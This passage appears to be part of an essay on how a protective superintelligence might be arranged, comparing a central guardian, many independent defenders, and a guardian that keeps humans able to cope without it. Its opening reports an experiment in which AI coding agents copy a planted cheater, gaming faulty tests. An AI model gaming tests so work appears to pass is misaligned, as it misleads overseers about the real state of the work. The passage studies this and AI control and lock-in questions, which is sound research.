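Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds.

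These results show how badly copies can fail as backups. If three agents each had a 7% chance of cheating and worked separately, all three would cheat about once in 2,900 attempts. If each had instead seen a cheat accepted and had a 94% chance of cheating, all three would cheat 83% of the time.

The experiments are less informative about an aligned superintelligence. The agents were ordinary models working on code, and the spread of cheating was limited. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Using models from several developers might therefore stop a bad habit from spreading, but it is hard to know which models will resist it. Vaid cites another study in which a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

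An aligned guardian's copies would be more likely to spread an honest mistake than to spread a cheat. For instance, one copy might wrongly record that a chemical was safe, and the others might rely on that record. The work on HAWK shows how separate judgement can help. One AI worker dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second kept working on it and made it work. If the second had accepted the first one's verdict, they might have missed the attack.

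### Three ways to arrange the protection

A protective superintelligence could try to prevent every catastrophe itself, act as one of many independent defenders, or protect people while keeping them able to manage without it. The table gives rough judgements of each design.

| Design | Lost liberty | Lock-in | Effect of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central guardian that forecasts and prevents | High, because it has to watch everyone | High, because nobody could replace it | Few errors, but a serious one could be fatal |
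| Many independent defenders and settlements | Varies from place to place | Low | Many errors, mostly local unless one defender can destroy the others |
| Guardian that keeps human institutions able to survive its failure | Moderate, mainly in emergencies | Low, if people really can replace it | Slower decisions, but a better chance of recovery |

Bostrom describes what thorough prevention by a central guardian might require. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be preparing an attack. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom does not endorse the system. He acknowledges that it could help despots, and that a world government could become a "single point of failure" that never let anyone try a better alternative.

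The best case for central prevention comes from technologies that no later defence could stop. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may want to cause mass destruction and be impossible to deter, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them gained access to a weapon that could destroy a city, and the guardian stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive that. But if a single weapon could kill everyone, the guardian would have to be practically perfect.

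Such prevention could also harm many innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might support imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 if there were 8,000 plotters. A superintelligence might make far fewer such mistakes, and Turchin argues that better foresight allows earlier action with less force. But people would have to trust its accusations without being able to check most of them.

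A protective superintelligence should favour many independent defenders. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) sets out *defensive acceleration*, the policy of speeding up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. It aims for safety that does not depend on "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which air filters are already running in most buildings, pocket devices detect the new virus in people's breath, and medical centres can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months, although only 60% of people follow the basic advice.

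Buterin argues that central authorities are often a source of risk, citing the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid-19 was airborne. People who discovered this themselves could act on it only if a central authority did not control the response. Buterin therefore prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He admits that local defences would fail if a hostile AI controlled the local authorities, broke into their systems, or persuaded people not to defend themselves.

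Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is preferable but thinks it is not always feasible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they cannot make everybody invulnerable. He also doubts that defenders could keep up with an AI that had a six-month lead. Tom Davidson replied that six months matters less if an attacker needs years to build the necessary infrastructure. In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might not be independent.

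Whether many defenders are safer than one depends on how much damage a single failure can do. If 20 powers each have a 1% chance per century of misusing a technology that could kill everyone, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If the damage stays local, having 20 powers is safer, because humanity survives unless all of them fail. Independent defenders and distant settlements therefore suit local and slowly spreading hazards, while the case for central control is stronger where one mistake anywhere could kill everyone.

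Bengio and colleagues list several ways to build resilience to AI, including keeping people involved in critical systems, so that essential functions continue if AI fails, and storing backups offline. A protective superintelligence could likewise prepare people to manage without it. It could train them to run power grids and hospitals, then withdraw from one region for a week without warning to see whether people there could cope.

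Keeping people able to run essential services without AI would be harder than keeping a manual switch. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, people who could run a hospital without AI might find that nobody could deliver its medicines. Bengio and colleagues report that people tend to trust AI systems more than they should, so human supervisors might approve whatever a protective superintelligence proposed. If it wrote all the manuals and backup software, those could contain its mistakes. Outside auditors and AI systems from other developers would help to find such mistakes.

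People would also need a way to stop the guardian or a dangerous rival. Buterin suggests letting large AI chips run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. Withholding approval could cut the world's AI computing by 90–99% for a year or two. The pause would help only if essential services could run without most of that computing, so it depends on the drills.

In Schwitzgebel's proposal, a guardian of this kind would be humble enough to take seriously the chance that people who know less are right, cautious enough to try small steps before large ones, and multilateral, meaning that it would seek others' approval before acting. One of Schwitzgebel's reasons is that a rule of always doing what seems best lets one mistaken decision-maker impose a risk on everybody. If any decision-maker could carry out a drastic measure alone, the 1% who favour it could do so even if the other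 99% oppose it.

Caution has risks of its own. A guardian that waited for wide agreement during a fast cyberattack would be useless, so people would have to authorise some emergency actions in advance. Schwitzgebel also mentions a Daoist version, in which the AI values human life as a nature lover values wild animals and lets events take their sometimes painful course. A commenter objected that this attitude could give an AI almost unlimited licence to "manage" people. An AI with this attitude would also be a poor guardian, because a protector has to intervene when a catastrophe threatens.

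The third design looks best unless the guardian is extremely reliable. Suppose the central guardian would cut the risk of extinction from other causes to 0.5% a century, while the third design would cut it only to 1%. If the guardian failed badly, humanity would die out half the time under the central design, but only one time in 20 if people could manage without it. With *g* as the chance of such a failure, the total risks are approximately:

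central guardian: 0.5% + 0.5*g*

guardian that people could do without: 1% + 0.05*g*

The central guardian is safer only if *g* is below about 1.1%. If *g* is 5%, the total risk is 3% with the central guardian and 1.25% with the alternative. These numbers are invented, but an aligned guardian would have to make the same comparison and include the chance that it was mistaken about its own reliability. It could still take central control of a few exceptionally dangerous activities, such as making certain pathogens, while leaving most defences to others.

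### What would change the choice

More reliable forecasts would favour prevention. One way to estimate how many hazards the guardian has missed is to have another AI system search separately and compare the lists:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both

If the lists have 60 and 50 hazards and share 30, the estimated total is 100. The two systems have found 80 between them, so about 20 remain. But systems that reason in similar ways will find the same hazards and miss the same ones. If the lists shared 45, the estimate would be that only about two remained, however many there really were.

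Earlier warnings would reduce the need for stockpiles. If a country needs 10 million respirators a day and its factories take 60 days to start supplying them, it needs a stock of 600 million to avoid a shortage. With 20 days' warning it needs 400 million, and with 60 days' warning it needs none. It still needs the full stock for hazards that arrive without warning.

The case for Buterin's approach would be stronger if defenders were more independent of one another, as long as no single defender could destroy everyone. Researchers could test for independence by giving AI systems from different developers the same misleading evidence and counting how often they made the same mistake. They should also repeat the test after letting the systems see one another's work. If nearly all the systems made the same mistakes, having many defenders might offer little more protection than having one.

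If idle capacity were cheaper, the case for general resilience would be stronger under all three designs. Competition could still discourage anyone from holding idle capacity, because those who did would fall behind those who didn't. An agreement that every major power keep the same share of its economy in reserve would remove that disadvantage, provided they could inspect one another's stores.
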